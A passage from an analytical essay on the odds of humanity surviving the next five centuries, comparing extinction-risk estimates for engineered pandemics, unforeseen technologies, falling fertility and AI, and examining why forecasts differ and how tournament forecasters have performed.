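| Other natural disasters | 0.01% | 0.0043% | No |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | |

Ord says his estimates are meant to give only the right order of magnitude. He and the superforecasters nearly agree about the risk from nuclear war, which supports Caves's first premise. They differ by a factor of 26 on AI and 330 on engineered pandemics. Ord's wider definition explains some of the difference, but probably not a factor of 330.

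Even if Caves is completely right about war, ecological damage and machines, the other threats Ord lists add up to a risk of about 8 per cent a century. At that rate, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for five centuries is 64 per cent. Removing nuclear war and machines from the superforecasters' total leaves a risk of about 0.55 per cent by 2100, and the chance of surviving five centuries at that rate is 97 per cent. The fourth premise therefore holds if the superforecasters are right, but not if Ord is.

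### Engineered pandemics

Clancy argues that advances in biology will soon let more people create dangerous new viruses, and that AI could reduce the expertise they need. But science also produces better vaccines and ways of detecting disease. To cause extinction, a pandemic would also have to reach isolated communities or strike together with another disaster.

Tournament participants estimated the chance that an engineered disease would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years before 2100. The experts' median was 10.25 per cent, about two and a half times the superforecasters' 4 per cent. But Clancy calculates from the tournament's forecasts that the experts expected 20 times as many deaths a year from the new biological dangers as the superforecasters did, and an annual extinction risk 140 times as high. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how bad the worst pandemics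 could be.

Clancy finds that both groups expected a "time of perils" in biology, a dangerous period that eventually ends. The experts' medians imply that the annual chance of an engineered pandemic on this scale is about 0.15 per cent until 2030, 0.36 per cent from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05 per cent in the second half of the century. But their forecasts for natural pandemics also rise and then fall, from 0.12 to 0.21 to 0.07 per cent. It is hard to see why natural diseases should be most dangerous in the 2030s and 2040s. Perhaps people hesitate to give large numbers even for long periods. If so, the apparent fall in risk is partly an illusion, and extending forecasts for 2100 over five centuries makes survival look too likely.

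### Technologies nobody has invented

A list of threats drawn up in 1900 would probably have left out nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and many more unforeseen threats could emerge over the next five hundred years. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that people could not avoid harmful inventions by giving up particular lines of research, because useful and harmful knowledge are too closely connected. He thought that only ending all technological progress would be enough, and he did not expect industrial society to accept that.

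New technology can also make people safer, for instance by deflecting asteroids or stopping epidemics, but this does not necessarily offset the risks it adds. If each century brought one new invention with a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, humanity's chance of surviving five centuries would be about 90 per cent, even if every other risk had vanished.

The superforecasters may have had such dangers in mind. Their figures for the separate threats in the table add up to less than half of their 1 per cent total for extinction. The gap could also be a statistical quirk, because the tournament asked about the total separately, and the median for a whole need not equal the sum of the medians for its parts. Their figures for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity come much closer, adding up to 8 per cent against a total of 9 per cent.

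Forecasters can also give too much weight to dangers that have caught their attention. Participants in the 2008 Oxford conference put the risk of extinction from nanotechnology weapons by 2100 at 5 per cent, the same as for superintelligent AI and five times as high as for nuclear war. In 2020 Ord grouped nanotechnology with other dangers and put their combined risk at 2 per cent. Today's list of dangers may look just as dated by 2050.

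### Too few births

Humanity could also die out if people have too few children. Swanson and Tayman use the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44, which fell by 7.5 per cent worldwide between 2019 and 2024. They assume that it keeps falling by the same percentage every five years and that death rates at each age stay the same. In their projection, the population drops to 2.8 billion in 2124 and 360 million in 2174. No one under 20 is left by 2284, and humanity is extinct by 2394. With United Nations data, extinction comes a few decades later, still within 500 years of the magazine's question.

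The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption is extreme. After a century of such falls, women would have about half a child each on average, fewer than in any country today. After two centuries, there would be about one child for every ten women. Fertility that stays low but stops falling is much less dangerous. The United Nations projects a population of about 10.3 billion in 2100, with 1.84 children per woman. If fertility stayed at that level, each generation would be about an eighth smaller than the one before, and there would still be more than a billion people in 2516.

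Extinction would also require every community to follow the trend. A group of a million people that grew by half a per cent a year would number about 12 million after 500 years. Swanson and Tayman consider it implausible that countries with low fertility will return to larger families, but one growing community would be enough for humanity to survive. Falling fertility is therefore a weak objection to Caves, although a smaller population might be less able to survive a disaster.

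### Why estimates differ so much

Beard and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the 66 sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion. Estimates based on data and models can also disagree. Two groups of researchers used the same model to estimate the risk that an accident in influenza research would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures then failed, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

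The risk is hard to estimate partly because a probability has no natural lower limit. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal contrasts this with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who knows little about the country can still rule out 10,000 people and 20 billion, but they have no comparable way to rule out a one in a thousand or a one in a trillion chance of disaster. A record of smaller disasters may not help. titotal takes a trend in data on over 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to an attack that kills everyone, which gives a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. If the trend line curved down slightly beyond the range of the data, the answer could be a thousand times smaller.

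The wording of a question can matter even more. The tournament's organisers asked 912 American graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up survey, they gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. If the yearly risk stayed constant for 500 years, the first answer would imply a survival chance of about 72 per cent, while the second would make survival practically certain.

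The follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. It also doesn't show that experts would shift as far. A member of the institute's staff, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect among experts who had already thought about the subject and superforecasters used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than most of the disagreements in the tables above.

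People also overestimate some risks and underestimate others. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5 per cent because a lower figure would sound arrogant, although the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Dividing an event into many steps can make it look too unlikely. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming that he had an even chance of getting through each of six stages. Trump won, and Silver's mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent when success at one made success at the next more likely. Estimates of extinction can go wrong in the same way, because a war that has destroyed one safeguard may well have damaged the others.

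Better methods can reduce some of these problems. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured procedures in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. They also rate Bayesian networks highly. These diagrams link events and give each link a probability, so they can show how one failure makes another more likely. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them where evidence is scarce. Experts can learn in a few hours to judge how uncertain they are about ordinary questions, but hardly any of those who have published extinction estimates report having learned to do this.

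### How the tournament's forecasters have done

The tournament followed much of this advice. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts wrote down their reasons, worked in teams and could revise their forecasts. As nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent.

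The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks than the rest. Among the top fifth of experts, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among all the AI experts. This is weak evidence for optimism, because that top fifth had only five people, and because superforecasters did well mainly by predicting one another, which is easier for a small group that often discusses forecasts.

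The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 per cent of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the study ended. The high figures may therefore partly reflect which experts were willing to spend months thinking about extinction.

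The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts that have come due, on 38 of the 172 questions. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in clean technology. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Overall the two groups did about equally well, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change.

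Short-range accuracy has so far not shown whose long-range forecasts to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. They found almost no correlation between participants' scores and their estimates of the risks by 2100. Most of the resolved questions concerned gradual trends or unlikely events that did not happen, and skill at forecasting those may have little to do with judging whether a pandemic or a machine could kill everyone.

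The superforecasters still have reason to revise their figures because of their errors about AI. They made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those who answered the later survey put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, but at 1 per cent if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. If such AI were certain to arrive by then, using 1 per cent for AI would raise their total risk by 2100 from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. If the risk continued at that rate for 500 years, the chance of survival would fall from 94 to about 90 per cent.
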